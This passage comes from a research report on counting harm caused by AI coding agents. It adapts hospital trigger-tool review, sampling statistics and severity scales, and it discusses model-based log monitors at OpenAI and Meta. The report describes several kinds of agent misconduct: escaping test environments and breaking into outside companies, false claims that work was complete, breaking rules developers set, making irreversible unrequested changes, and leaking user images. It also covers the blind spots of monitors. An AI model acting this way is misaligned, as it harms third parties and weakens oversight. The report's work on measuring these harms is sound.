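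Eggenschwiler and colleagues examined one characteristic at a time, so these comparisons may partly reflect other differences between the studies. Inexperienced reviewers, for example, may have worked in hospitals with healthier patients or thinner charts. Poor reporting also limited the analysis, since 82 percent of the studies did not state whether they counted harm from omitted care. If two AI companies each used their own reviewers to check their logs, a difference between their harm rates could easily come from the reviewers.

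### A trigger list for agent logs

No published study appears to have tested a list of triggers against a full reading of agent logs. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) covers failures of AI in medicine, but it adapts a different hospital practice, the meetings in which doctors discuss deaths and complications. It lists what investigators should establish, such as the model version and whether monitoring should have detected the event. The list helps them investigate a known failure, but not find or count others.

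The following list is a proposed adaptation of the hospital method, written with coding agents mainly in mind.

| Trigger in the log | Harm it points to | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A restore from backup | Lost or corrupted data | Data that had no backup, and losses that nobody has noticed |
| A reverted commit (a saved set of code changes that someone has undone) | Broken code or a faulty release | Faults that someone repaired with new code, and damage outside the code |
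| The user writes "stop" or "undo" | An unwanted action, under way or just finished | Sessions that nobody is watching, and users who repair the damage themselves |
| A deletion outside the task folder | Loss of files or systems that were not part of the task | Wrong deletions inside the folder, and files that the agent overwrites |
| A claim of completion followed by a failure | Defects that the user relied on or released | Failures after the session ends, and defects that cause no error message |

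The deletion and restore triggers are meant to detect data loss, which seems to be the most common kind of serious harm. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a collection of 199 publicly known incidents, includes 72 that caused harm in real use. Data loss was the main harm in 32 of these, followed by data disclosure and agents breaking out of their restricted environments, with 10 each. Like any collection of published incidents, this one over-represents harms that people notice, such as a missing database.

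The list does not cover disclosure, which is a serious gap. A user can restore a deleted file but has nothing to restore after an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, and may never find out that it happened. The same collection describes coding agents that pushed internal screenshots to public repositories from employees' accounts. To catch such cases, researchers could add a trigger for any file or message that an agent sends to a destination the user did not name.

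Each trigger also produces false alarms. Developers revert commits because they change their minds, and discarding an agent's work is normal. In one dataset of command-line sessions that Tang and colleagues cite, only 44 percent of agent-written code survived into the final commits. The wording of the "stop" trigger also affects the number of false alarms. In the same dataset, users pushed back against 41 percent of the agent's outputs but interrupted the agent in only 5 percent of interactions. A trigger that fired at every expression of displeasure would therefore flag a large share of sessions, and an interruption is probably a better sign of something urgent.

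The deleted user pool would meet the "stop" trigger, since the developer told the agent to stop changing things. The hypothetical web shop that charged forty customers twice would not meet any trigger, because the agent's tests passed, the user was satisfied, and the customers discovered the double charges on their bank statements. Reviewers might still find this case if they waited a month and the user came back to revert the update, which is a good reason to search later sessions on the same project.

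A simple program can search for such signs with very little computation and without using a model to read the logs. In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) propose a method of this type for choosing which agent logs people should inspect. According to the documentation of Plano, a software project that describes the method, 82 percent of the logs it selected were informative, against 54 percent of randomly chosen logs, so reviewers got about one and a half times as many informative logs for the same effort. The logs came from τ-bench, a test with simulated tasks, and an informative log need not contain a harm. The result therefore supports the use of easily computed signals in general, but not any particular list of triggers for harm.

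A hospital study planned by Kannukene and colleagues offers a model for testing a new list of triggers. Their list was for patients with several chronic illnesses. They would collect triggers from earlier studies and have a panel of doctors, nurses and a pharmacologist choose among them. One team would then search 90 randomly selected charts for the chosen triggers, while two physicians who did not know that team's results read all 90 charts in full. The researchers would drop any trigger with a positive predictive value under 5 percent. If the whole list found fewer than 80 percent of the adverse events, they would bring back the triggers the panel had disagreed about most and test again.

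The same plan would work for agents, but it would need far more than 90 records. Judging by the rates in the studies they cite, the Estonian team could expect 18 to 32 of their 90 charts to contain an adverse event. If harm occurs in 1 percent of agent sessions, 90 sessions would contain one harm or none, and researchers would have to read about 3,000 in full to find 30. This amount of reading is probably the biggest practical obstacle to validating a trigger list for agents.

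### Estimating the harms that no trigger catches

The rarity of harm also rules out the hospital sampling plan. If 1 percent of sessions involved a harm, a team that reviewed 20 sessions a month would find about one harm every five months. A better plan is to oversample sessions with a trigger, where harms are concentrated, and include some without one. *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) similarly advises developers to combine a random baseline with targeted signals.

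To see how reviewers can turn such a sample into a rate, suppose an agent runs 100,000 sessions in a month and 4,000 of them contain at least one trigger. Reviewers read a random 400 of those 4,000 sessions and a random 400 of the other 96,000.

| | With a trigger | Without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 4,000 | 96,000 |
| Sessions reviewed | 400 | 400 |
| Reviewed sessions with a harm | 80 (20%) | 2 (0.5%) |
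| Estimated harmful sessions | 800 | 480 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | about 650 to 970 | about 60 to 1,700 |

The estimated total is 800 + 480 = 1,280 harmful sessions, or 1.28 percent of all sessions. The triggers flag 800 of the harmful sessions, a sensitivity of 62.5 percent. Dividing the 82 harms by the 800 sessions that the reviewers read would give 10.25 percent, which is about eight times too high because half of those sessions had a trigger, compared with only 4 percent of all sessions.

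Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the two harms found in sessions without a trigger. The reviewers read one in ten of the sessions with a trigger, so each harm found there counts as 10 in the estimated total. They read only one in 240 of the other sessions, so each harm found there counts as 240. If they had found three harms in those sessions instead of two, the estimated total would have risen from 1,280 to 1,520.

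The standard formula for the variance of each estimate is N² × p(1 − p) ÷ n, where N is the number of sessions in the group, p is the share with a harm and n is the number reviewed. The variance is 6,400 for the sessions with a trigger and about 114,600 for those without, which is 95 percent of the total variance. If the estimate of harmful sessions with a trigger stays at 800 and the estimate for those without ranges from 60 to 1,700, the rate of harm could be from about 0.9 to 2.5 percent, and the sensitivity of the triggers could be from 93 percent down to 32 percent. Even if reviewers had found no harm in the 400 sessions without a trigger, there could still have been 700 harmful sessions among the 96,000.

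The main benefit of triggers is that they give researchers many more cases to grade, classify and learn from. The reviewers in the example found 82 harms. If they had ignored triggers and read 800 sessions drawn at random from all 100,000, they would have found around 10. Triggers improve the precision of the rate only modestly. The standard error of the total was about 350 sessions in the example, and it would have been about 400 with the random sample.

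Reading more sessions without a trigger would narrow the range. Reading 1,600 of them instead of 400 would halve the standard error for that group. At 20 minutes a session, the original 800 sessions take one reviewer about 270 hours, and the additional 1,200 would take 400 more. Reading all 100,000 would take over 33,000 hours, so some researchers want models to do the reading.

Another way is to improve the triggers. Reviewers can examine each harm that had no trigger, ask what in the log could have revealed it, and add that sign to the list. The new rate remains comparable with the old one because the estimate covers all sessions, whatever the triggers are. Griffin and Resar say that rates also remain comparable when the hospital list changes, since hospitals track harms and not triggers. A company that published only the harms it found through triggers could lower its apparent rate by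 deleting a trigger.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewed sessions are independent, but Tang and colleagues found that they often aren't. If an agent session included a breakdown that the developer complained about, the next session on the same project had a 52 percent chance of including one, compared with 34 percent otherwise. A study that took many of its sessions from a few projects would have wider ranges than those in the table.

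### Developer pushback as a trigger

Tang and colleagues came closest to a trigger review of real agent logs, although they don't describe it that way. Their trigger was pushback, a message in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. They had a model, GPT-5.4, search all 20,574 sessions they could collect instead of drawing a random sample. Most of the sessions came from chat histories that developers had saved in public code repositories, and the rest came from developers who had agreed to publish their sessions.

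The model read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only given an instruction in the third. It had to support every episode with word-for-word quotations. A check of 100 of the 29,896 candidates found that the model sometimes flagged conduct that the developer had not minded, and sometimes attributed problems to the agent that the log could not show. Tang and colleagues added the second pass to remove such cases, which left 16,118 episodes.

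Two human experts then examined 200 of the remaining episodes and accepted 93 percent as genuine. They also read 30 sessions to check for anything the model had missed, and gave it an average of 1.77 out of 2 for completeness. These results are good evidence that the model can find complaints, but much weaker evidence that it can find harm, because few of the episodes damaged a system.

The episodes took seven main forms. The percentages add up to more than 100 because an episode could have more than one form.

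| Form of failure | All | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule or limit that the developer had set | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Writing faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosing the technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
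| Running malformed commands | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

The proposed "claim of completion" trigger is meant to detect misreporting. In one session, a developer asked an agent to confirm item by item that a task was finished and working, and the agent answered that all ten parts were complete. When the developer tried the feature, it immediately gave an error because a column was missing from the database. A program could flag this session by searching for a claim of success followed soon after by an error message.

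Command-line agents broke explicit rules more often than agents in a code editor, which more often wrote faulty code. When command-line agents caused damage, it reached the wider project or an outside system in 39 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent for agents in the editor. This is plausible because developers tend to give command-line agents larger jobs, including deployment. But the two groups also used different agents for different work, and most of the command-line sessions came from a different source. When Tang and colleagues compared only sessions from the same source, the differences were smaller but in the same direction.

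Because the study covers only complaints, it misses failures that developers fix without comment. A developer who spots a small mistake in the editor may correct or undo it without telling the agent. Tang and colleagues expect faulty code to go unreported more often than broken rules, because people tend to complain when an agent ignores an instruction. If they are right, the table understates the share of faulty code, especially for the editor.

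Developers also miss things. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with seventeen developers, who said they checked their agents' work by sampling and rules of thumb rather than reviewing all of it. It also cites a study in which four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's output. Both groups are small, but such incomplete checking would make pushback a weaker trigger where agents work longest without supervision.

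Some of the missing harms may have been among the candidates that Tang and colleagues rejected. About 15 percent of these, or some 2,060, described an action that the developer had neither requested nor visibly objected to. Rejecting them was correct in a study of complaints, but an adjudicator in a study of harm would have to look at them, because an unrequested change that nobody objects to may be welcome, may be harmless, or may have done damage that nobody has discovered yet.

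In the terms of the invented example, Tang and colleagues have an estimate for the sessions with a trigger but none for the sessions without one. Other researchers could supply the missing estimate, because the team has published its labels and the program that collects most of the sessions. Reviewers could draw a few hundred sessions that contain no pushback and read them in full for signs of harm.

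## The case for having models read every log

OpenAI's own employees produce about 100,000 coding sessions with AI agents every day or two, far more than people could read. But agent logs are digital from the start, so a company that pays for the computing could have models search every session for harm instead of sampling.

### What full reading offers

The main argument for having models read every log is that some severe harms are too rare to show up in a sample. If agents caused serious harm in one session in 10,000, people would have to read about 300,000 sessions to find 30 cases. A full set of ten million sessions would contain about 1,000 cases, enough to compare one tool or model version with another.

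Triggers reduce the work of review only for harms that leave an expected sign. A model that reads the whole session could also catch harms that leave no such sign, for example by checking the address an agent sent a confidential file to against the user's request.

A model can also read a session while the agent is still working, whereas hospital reviewers wait until the patient has gone home. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Meta. The system checks coding agents' sessions at regular intervals and, when it detects misbehaviour, sends the agent advice on how to recover. For 15 days it ran on half of the live traffic, where agents made fewer failed tool calls, processed less text per session and needed fewer interventions by engineers.

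The researchers also used a model to classify whether agents recovered after the advice. It labeled 91 percent of 5,194 sessions with a single intervention as "recovered". In a manual check of a few dozen labels, about 86 percent of the "recovered" ones were right, so the true share may be closer to 80 percent.

A company can also go back to old logs with new questions. A hospital that changes its definition of harm has to pay nurses and physicians to read the charts again, but an AI company can rerun a program. OpenAI began a review of this kind after its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that the review covers about 50 petabytes of records, which OpenAI estimates would take a person 66 million years to read as plain text. Models narrow the results of a broad search in three passes,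 and human investigators then look at each remaining case.

The review runs on about 7,000 advanced chips and costs more than half a million dollars a day. A month of it costs more than the US AI Safety Institute's budget for 2024, so few organisations could afford a review on this scale.

### What OpenAI found in its employees' sessions

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that a model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was already reading about 99.9 percent of the sessions of the coding agents that its own employees use. The model receives the whole conversation, including the agent's actions and reasoning, and looks for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. Human reviewers receive the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The remaining 0.1 percent are mainly sessions in unusual or local set-ups that OpenAI's monitoring system does not yet reach.

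In five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or fewer than one per 10,000 sessions. Many of these came from staff deliberately testing the system. In real use, the monitor raised no alerts at the highest level. According to OpenAI, it flagged every case that employees reported independently, along with others that nobody had reported.

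The match with employees' reports is encouraging, but it doesn't establish the monitor's sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds. Employees report what they notice, and conspicuous cases are probably the easiest for a model to find too. Suppose that 1,000 sessions go wrong, 200 of them obviously and 800 subtly. The monitor flags all 200 obvious cases and a quarter of the subtle ones, so its sensitivity is 40 percent. If employees report 20 of the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones, the monitor will still have caught everything they reported.

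Testing a monitor on a short list of reported cases would prove little, even if the cases were a random selection. A monitor that finds only 86 percent of cases has a 5 percent chance of catching all 20 in a sample of 20. The few adverse events that hospital staff reported would likewise have been a poor test of the Global Trigger Tool.

OpenAI could measure sensitivity better by planting sessions with known harms among the real ones and counting how many of the planted sessions the monitor flags. This would test only for harms that somebody had thought of. People could instead read a random sample of sessions in full, but if harm is rare they would need a very large sample.

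A model that checks the work of the same or a similar model may also share its blind spots, and a model that was trying to conceal something might not report itself. OpenAI has several monitors read each session, some of them older models, which gives partial protection. The company said in March that it had not detected any real case of sabotage, but this is much weaker evidence than it sounds because the monitors' sensitivity is unknown.

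### Why Meta's rate is thousands of times higher

Nanda and colleagues found misbehaviour in 29 percent of coding sessions at Meta. That is at least 2,900 times the rate of moderate alerts at OpenAI, but the two companies counted different things.

The Meta team began with hundreds of sessions that developers had marked with a "Dislike" button, sorted the problems into types, and set up a model to detect each type. They required a precision, or positive predictive value, of at least 80 percent, so at least four in five flagged sessions had to contain the problem. These classifiers run on 10 percent of daily production traffic, or about 8,000 sessions. The 29 percent figure comes from a separate random sample of about 42,900 sessions over five weeks.

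| Misbehaviour at Meta | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Not following the user's instructions | 16.0% |
| Repeatedly failing to use a tool correctly | 14.0% |
| Making changes that nobody requested | 6.6% |
| Getting stuck in a loop | 5.2% |
| At least one of these | 29.2% |

Most of these problems waste time. Meta would count an agent calling a tool with the wrong settings four times in a row, but this should not trigger a moderate alert from OpenAI's monitor. If OpenAI used Meta's classifiers, it would probably find loops and failed tool calls in a large share of its own sessions too. So the two figures don't show whose agents are safer, and neither is a rate of harm. Meta's categories do not record severity, so an unrequested change could be a stray comment in the code or a deleted table of customer data.

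The 80 percent requirement suits Meta's purpose, which is to correct agents without interrupting them for no reason. It doesn't by itself give the true rate of misbehaviour, because the classifiers also miss some cases:

true rate = share of sessions flagged × precision ÷ sensitivity

If the overall precision were exactly 80 percent, the true rate would be about 23 percent if the classifiers missed nothing and about 39 percent if they found only 60 percent of cases.

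Comparisons between models are less sensitive to such errors, as long as the classifiers make the same mistakes with each model. Nanda and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 13.2 percent of sessions, against 18.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but got stuck in loops more often (3.6 percent against 2.2 percent). Engineers may have given the two models different work, which could explain part of the differences.

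### False alarms when harm is rare

As with triggers, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when harm is rare. Suppose agents run 10 million sessions and 1,000 of them involve harm. A model that reads every log with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent would correctly flag about 900 harmful sessions and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
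|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a harm | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Sessions without a harm | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| All sessions | 10,899 | 9,989,101 | 10,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,899 alarms, about 8 percent, are real. A company that published its alarms as harms would report almost eleven times as many harms as occurred, even though its model classifies 99.9 percent of sessions correctly.

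Raising the specificity to 99.99 percent would cut the false alarms to about 1,000, and nearly half of all alarms would then be real. OpenAI's moderate alerts must have met this standard, because they occurred in fewer than one session in 10,000. Even if every alert had been false, the specificity would have been above 99.99 percent. But a monitor can reach a high specificity by flagging very little, and may then miss many harms.

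Having a second model read the flagged sessions helps more. If it keeps 95 percent of the real cases and rejects 99 percent of the false ones, 855 real alarms and about 100 false ones remain, so roughly 90 percent are real. This is why OpenAI's review uses several passes. The gain depends on the two models making different mistakes. If both misread the same unusual but harmless command, the false alarm remains. Tang and colleagues used the same approach on complaints, and their second pass rejected 46 percent of the candidates from the first.

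### Correcting the count for errors

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they survey a population with an imperfect test for a disease. The share of people who test positive, or of sessions that a model flags, is the apparent rate. It combines true and false alarms:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this equation for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

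true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the apparent rate is 10,899 in 10 million, or 0.0010899. The correction gives (0.0010899 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), which is 0.0001, or 1,000 harms in 10 million sessions. This is the right answer because the example uses the exact specificity. A real company has to estimate the specificity, and a tiny error in that estimate makes the corrected count badly wrong.

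| Assumed specificity | Estimated number of harms |
|---|---|
| 99.91% | 2,112 |
| 99.90% (correct) | 1,000 |
| 99.89% | −112 |

The calculation gives an impossible negative number of harms because a specificity of 99.89 percent implies about 11,000 false alarms, which is more than the 10,899 alarms in total. People would have to check about 380,000 harmless sessions to estimate the specificity to within 0.01 percentage points. At 20 minutes each, this would take about 128,000 hours, and the estimated number of harms could still be anywhere from zero to about 2,100.

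The correction works much better for common events. If Meta's classifiers had a combined sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, the 29.2 percent would become 32.3 percent. If the specificity were really 94 percent, it would become 31.4 percent, so an error a hundred times larger than the one in the table changes the result by only 0.9 percentage points.

For rare harms, having people check a sample of the alarms is more efficient. If they read a random 1,000 of the 10,899 flagged sessions, they should find about 83 real harms. That would put the total number of flagged sessions with real harms at about 900, with a margin of error of roughly 180, and the reading would take only about 330 hours. This method assumes that the people judge correctly, and how far models and human graders agree is a separate question.

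Checking alarms cannot reveal the harms that the model missed. In the example, the model missed 100 harms among almost 10 million unflagged sessions, so a random sample of 100,000 of those sessions would contain about one. If the model's sensitivity were 45 percent instead of 90 percent, the same 900 confirmed alarms would imply 2,000 harms instead of 1,000. A company that has a model read every log and checks the alarms can therefore publish a trustworthy minimum, but it needs good evidence about sensitivity before it can publish a total.

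### How the counts rose in 2026

The number of harms counted depends strongly on how hard people search, as events in the second half of 2026 showed. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers. A week later, OpenAI said it was also finding "a small number of cases" in which models had used accounts on other outside services without permission.

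Other companies then searched their own records. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Anthropic's announcement that models under test had broken into three outside companies earlier in the year. Nobody had detected the break-ins at the time. *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reported that Google and Meta found similar behaviour once they looked. Outside researchers found many of OpenAI's cases before the company did. Fortune (2026) described a chemistry wiki, built by a high school teacher, that agents had edited close to 30 times between May and July.

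A person briefed on the matter told Seetharaman and colleagues that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September, and the number kept rising as staff went through the logs. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour. Most had no known effect in the real world. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity and expected to notify more.

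Much of this increase came from finding old events. For example, OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June. Zahn reports that the company's review found the activity in mid-August and that the agencies learned of it between 10 and 24 September. A chart of incidents by date of discovery would show a surge in late summer, but it would be a poor guide to when agents misbehaved.

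The published totals also count different things, so together they don't show a trend. One incident can involve hundreds of agents, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. The tens of thousands of episodes cover two companies and include failed attempts and tests in which staff tried to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI notifies an organisation even when it is unclear whether the information OpenAI's agents reached was meant to be public, so a notice does not prove a break-in.

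The number of tests also makes large totals likely. Mills reports that Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. In one set of experiments, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs on tasks it could not solve any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 escape attempts.

Leaving false alarms aside, the number of events that a company finds is

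events found = events that occurred × share of logs searched × sensitivity

An increase in any of the three terms raises the count. To learn whether agents are becoming safer, a company should run the same version of its reading model on logs from both periods. When a better model replaces that one, the company can run both models on one sample of old logs to see how much of the change in the count comes from switching models.

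Even after more searching, the Hugging Face incident remains the most severe case OpenAI has identified, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, and security staff at both companies had detected it before the large review began. This weakens the argument that companies need to read every log to find the worst events. But Anthropic discovered its three break-ins, which were also serious, only when it went back and looked.

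### Alerts, coverage and the missing customers

Finding a sign of trouble does not help if people misjudge it. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity on 27 June, more than three weeks before the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. Another team had seen related behaviour a month earlier. In a count of missed harms, these would be failures of triage, because people had already seen the signs.

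A system that reads every log can also miss an event because it is looking for the wrong thing. Anthropic had real-time monitoring during its tests, CTech reported, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, nobody had configured it for the kind of event that occurred.

The 99.9 percent in OpenAI's March report refers to its employees' coding sessions, while the activity in its later review came from training and evaluation runs. The later discoveries therefore don't contradict the low rate of alerts in March. They also don't show how often customers' agents cause harm, because companies often test models on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior, with some safeguards turned off.

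Studies should still count harm from training and testing, because it can affect people outside the company. OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, and Seetharaman and colleagues explain that the agents had access to the images because the company trains its models partly on anonymised user data. But a training run has no user and is not the kind of session that a hospital-style rate requires. A sound study would count training, testing, employees' use and customers' use separately, each with its own denominator.

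No AI company appears to have published a comparable count for its customers' sessions. Those sessions are also the hardest to cover, since companies store no logs for some customers. If those customers agreed, a model could read their sessions as they happen and save only its verdict, but then no person could check whether an alarm was real.

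## What counts as one harm, and how severity is graded

Two teams can read the same logs correctly and still publish very different totals if one counts every annoyance and the other only lasting damage, or if one counts 500 wrongly deleted files as 500 harms and the other counts them as one. Hospital researchers handle these choices with a shared severity scale and written counting rules. Researchers who study AI agents have several severity scales but no common one.

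### The medication-error index

The severity scale in the Global Trigger Tool comes from an index of medication errors by NCC MERP (2022), a US council for preventing such errors. *1 in 3 patients harmed during hospital stay* (O'Reilly, 2011) gives the severity of the 354 harms that Classen and colleagues found with the tool.

| Category | Outcome | Harms found |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | Not counted |
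| B | An error that does not reach the patient | Not counted |
| C | An error that reaches the patient but does no harm | Not counted |
| D | An error that reaches the patient and requires monitoring to confirm that it did no harm, or treatment to prevent harm | Not counted |
| E | Temporary harm that requires treatment | 204 |
| F | Temporary harm that leads to a hospital stay or prolongs one | 124 |
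| G | Permanent harm | 8 |
| H | Harm that requires treatment to keep the patient alive | 14 |
| I | Death | 4 |

Reviewers using the tool count only categories E to I, since A to D cover hazards and near misses. Griffin and Resar note that 90 to 95 percent of reported errors injure nobody, so a count of errors would consist mostly of harmless events. They also think that doctors and managers respond better to a count of injuries than to a count of mistakes, which invites blame. They dropped the word "error" from categories E to I of the index, so a complication of faultless surgery counts too.

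A higher category doesn't always mean a more lasting harm. A patient who stops breathing after a dose of a painkiller and recovers within hours on a ventilator belongs in category H, one step above a permanent injury. Experienced reviewers use H only when the patient would have died without treatment within about an hour, because otherwise antibiotics for an ordinary wound infection would count as life-saving.

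The lower boundary is vaguer. Griffin and Resar treat one or two bouts of nausea after surgery as a "minor episode", which reviewers ignore, and nausea that lasts a day or more despite treatment as a category E harm. They suggest reviewers ask themselves whether they would be happy if the event happened to them. Each hospital's team sets its own threshold, and Griffin and Resar admit that this will make some people question the measure. The threshold matters a great deal because 58 percent of the harms in the table are in category E, just above it.

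### Severity and location of damage in coding sessions

The index describes injuries to the body, so it has no category for a deleted file or a lost customer. Tang and colleagues built a scale for coding agents that grades each episode by the damage to the developer's systems. Each episode gets the highest level that applies.

| Severity | Meaning | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent proposed something wrong, but the developer did not act on it | 0.08% |
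| Effort or trust only | The developer spent real attention on misleading output, but no system suffered damage | 90.50% |
| Easily reversed damage | The developer can undo the change within the conversation or with a quick revert | 8.44% |
| Damage that is hard to reverse | Repair takes substantial reconstruction or is impossible | 0.07% |
| Unobservable | The log does not show the outcome | 0.91% |

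For the 1,372 episodes with damage, they also recorded where it fell. The following numbers come from converting their percentages back into episodes.

| Location of the damage | Easily reversed | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| The code the agent was working on | 1,039 | 1 |
| The rest of the project, including its saved history | 250 | 4 |
| Settings and installed software | 28 | 1 |
| Outside systems, such as a live website | 44 | 5 |

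Damage to outside systems was hard to reverse in 5 of 49 cases, compared with 1 of 1,040 for the code itself. Eleven cases are too few for precise shares, but the pattern makes sense because developers keep old versions of their code, while a customer database or a published release often has no such backup. In most of the eleven cases, the agent had gone beyond what the developer authorised. For example, one agent finalised a release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it.

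"Damage" has a low threshold on this scale. In one episode, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in widescreen. Tang and colleagues' model graded this as easily reversed damage, but a hospital reviewer would probably call it a minor episode.

A low grade can also hide a serious fault. When the agent wrongly confirmed that all ten parts of a task were complete, the harm was graded "effort or trust only" because the developer tried the feature at once and found the error. If the developer had believed the agent and released the feature, the same false claim could have caused much more damage.

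The unobservable episodes deserve more attention than their small share suggests, because there were about 147 of them, 13 times the number with damage that was hard to reverse. If one in ten ended in such damage, the true number of severe cases would be more than double the published number.

### Whether lost effort is a harm

The headline rate depends mostly on how researchers treat effort-only episodes, which account for nearly all of the difference between 78 and 6.7 episodes per 100 sessions.

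The argument for including effort-only episodes is that developers' time costs money. If each of the roughly 14,600 episodes took ten minutes to sort out, developers lost about 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. That time could easily cost more than the eleven severe cases. Developers who have learned to distrust an agent may also spend time checking work that was correct.

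On the other hand, some correction is a normal part of working with anyone. One developer asked whether a page could have pagination and got a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when the developer seems to have wanted numbered pages. The request allowed either reading, and Tang and colleagues trace about 15 percent of episodes to instructions that left such gaps. An agent may also save far more time in a session than it wastes, which can make up for a lost hour but not for deleting a customer's account.

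It is probably best to report lost effort in hours, separately from the harm rate. A single total combining the two would mostly measure lost effort, and doubling the severe cases from 11 to 22 would raise it by less than 0.1%.

### Incidents, hazards and severity scores

The OECD paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) divides events by whether harm occurred. An AI incident leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard could plausibly lead to one of these, so near misses count as hazards. A serious incident involves death or serious harm, and a disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society.

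The definition of an incident sets no minimum amount of harm. Harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation, so on a plain reading a five-dollar overcharge is an AI incident. Perset and Aranda also let each country decide what counts as serious. Their scheme works for deciding whether an event belongs in a collection, but a company can't use it to determine whether its agents' harms are getting worse.

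The OECD's monitor uses language models to apply these definitions to news stories. If articles about the same event receive different labels, the event gets the most common one, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor labeled the break-in at Hugging Face an "incident". In the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, an AI-generated explanation classes the break-in as disruption of critical infrastructure, although the summary above it mentions no loss of customer data. Whether a company that hosts AI models is critical infrastructure is debatable. The break-in would probably count as an incident anyway, as harm to property, but it might not count as a serious one.

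An older scale in the AI Incident Database has severity levels, but it mixes harm with near misses. Its "severe" level includes events that killed a small number of people and events that "almost" did. Under the hospital rule, only the deaths and injuries would count.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) used a language model to score the database's incidents on ten types of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and loss of privacy. The model first summarised the reports and identified the harms. In a separate request, it rated their severity from that summary alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. In spot checks, about 20 percent of incidents had a rating that differed from a person's by one or two points.

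MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now grades 13 types of harm on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. The scale covers single incidents, so it misses harms that build up across many small events. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the university, gave experts a similar scale for a study of AI risks. The lowest level of that scale runs from no financial loss to $10,000. Most of the agent harms described so far would probably fall into that level, along with events that caused no financial loss.

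Researchers who score each type of harm separately don't have to decide whether a privacy breach is worse than a financial loss. Mylius does not claim that a 3 for one type equals a 3 for another. But researchers then have many numbers and no ranking. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes a version of the tracker's data that rates direct, indirect and inferred harm separately, which gives 30 severity scores for each of 1,498 incidents, or 44,940 in total.

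### A proposed severity scale for agent harms

The following scale is an untested proposal. It borrows the hospital rule that only actual harm counts, and it considers reversibility, as Tang and colleagues do. It adds the size of the loss, who bears it and when somebody noticed it. Harm to a person's health would still be graded with the medical categories E to I.

An adjudicator first estimates the value of what the agent damaged, before any repair. A small loss is under $1,000, a medium one is $1,000 to $100,000, and a large one is more than that. For leaked private data, size depends on the number of people whose data leaked, with limits at 10 and 1,000. The adjudicator then grades the harm from 1 to 5, based on the size of the loss and the outcome of any repair.

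| | Small loss | Medium loss | Large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully reversed | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Partly reversed | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Permanent | 2 | 4 | 5 |

A leak is always permanent, because nobody can make the recipient forget the data. Grade 0 covers lost effort and any damage that the user can undo within ten minutes with no other loss, such as the changed slides. Researchers would report grade 0 separately, in hours.

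Two letters follow the number. The first is U if only the user bears the loss and T if a third party bears any of it. The second is S if somebody noticed the harm during the session, L if somebody noticed later, and N if nobody knew until a reviewer found it. These letters don't change the grade, because a loss of $500 is the same size whoever bears it and whenever somebody notices it. Researchers can use them to pick out the harms that matter for a particular purpose. For instance, the share marked N shows how much a system based on users' reports would miss.

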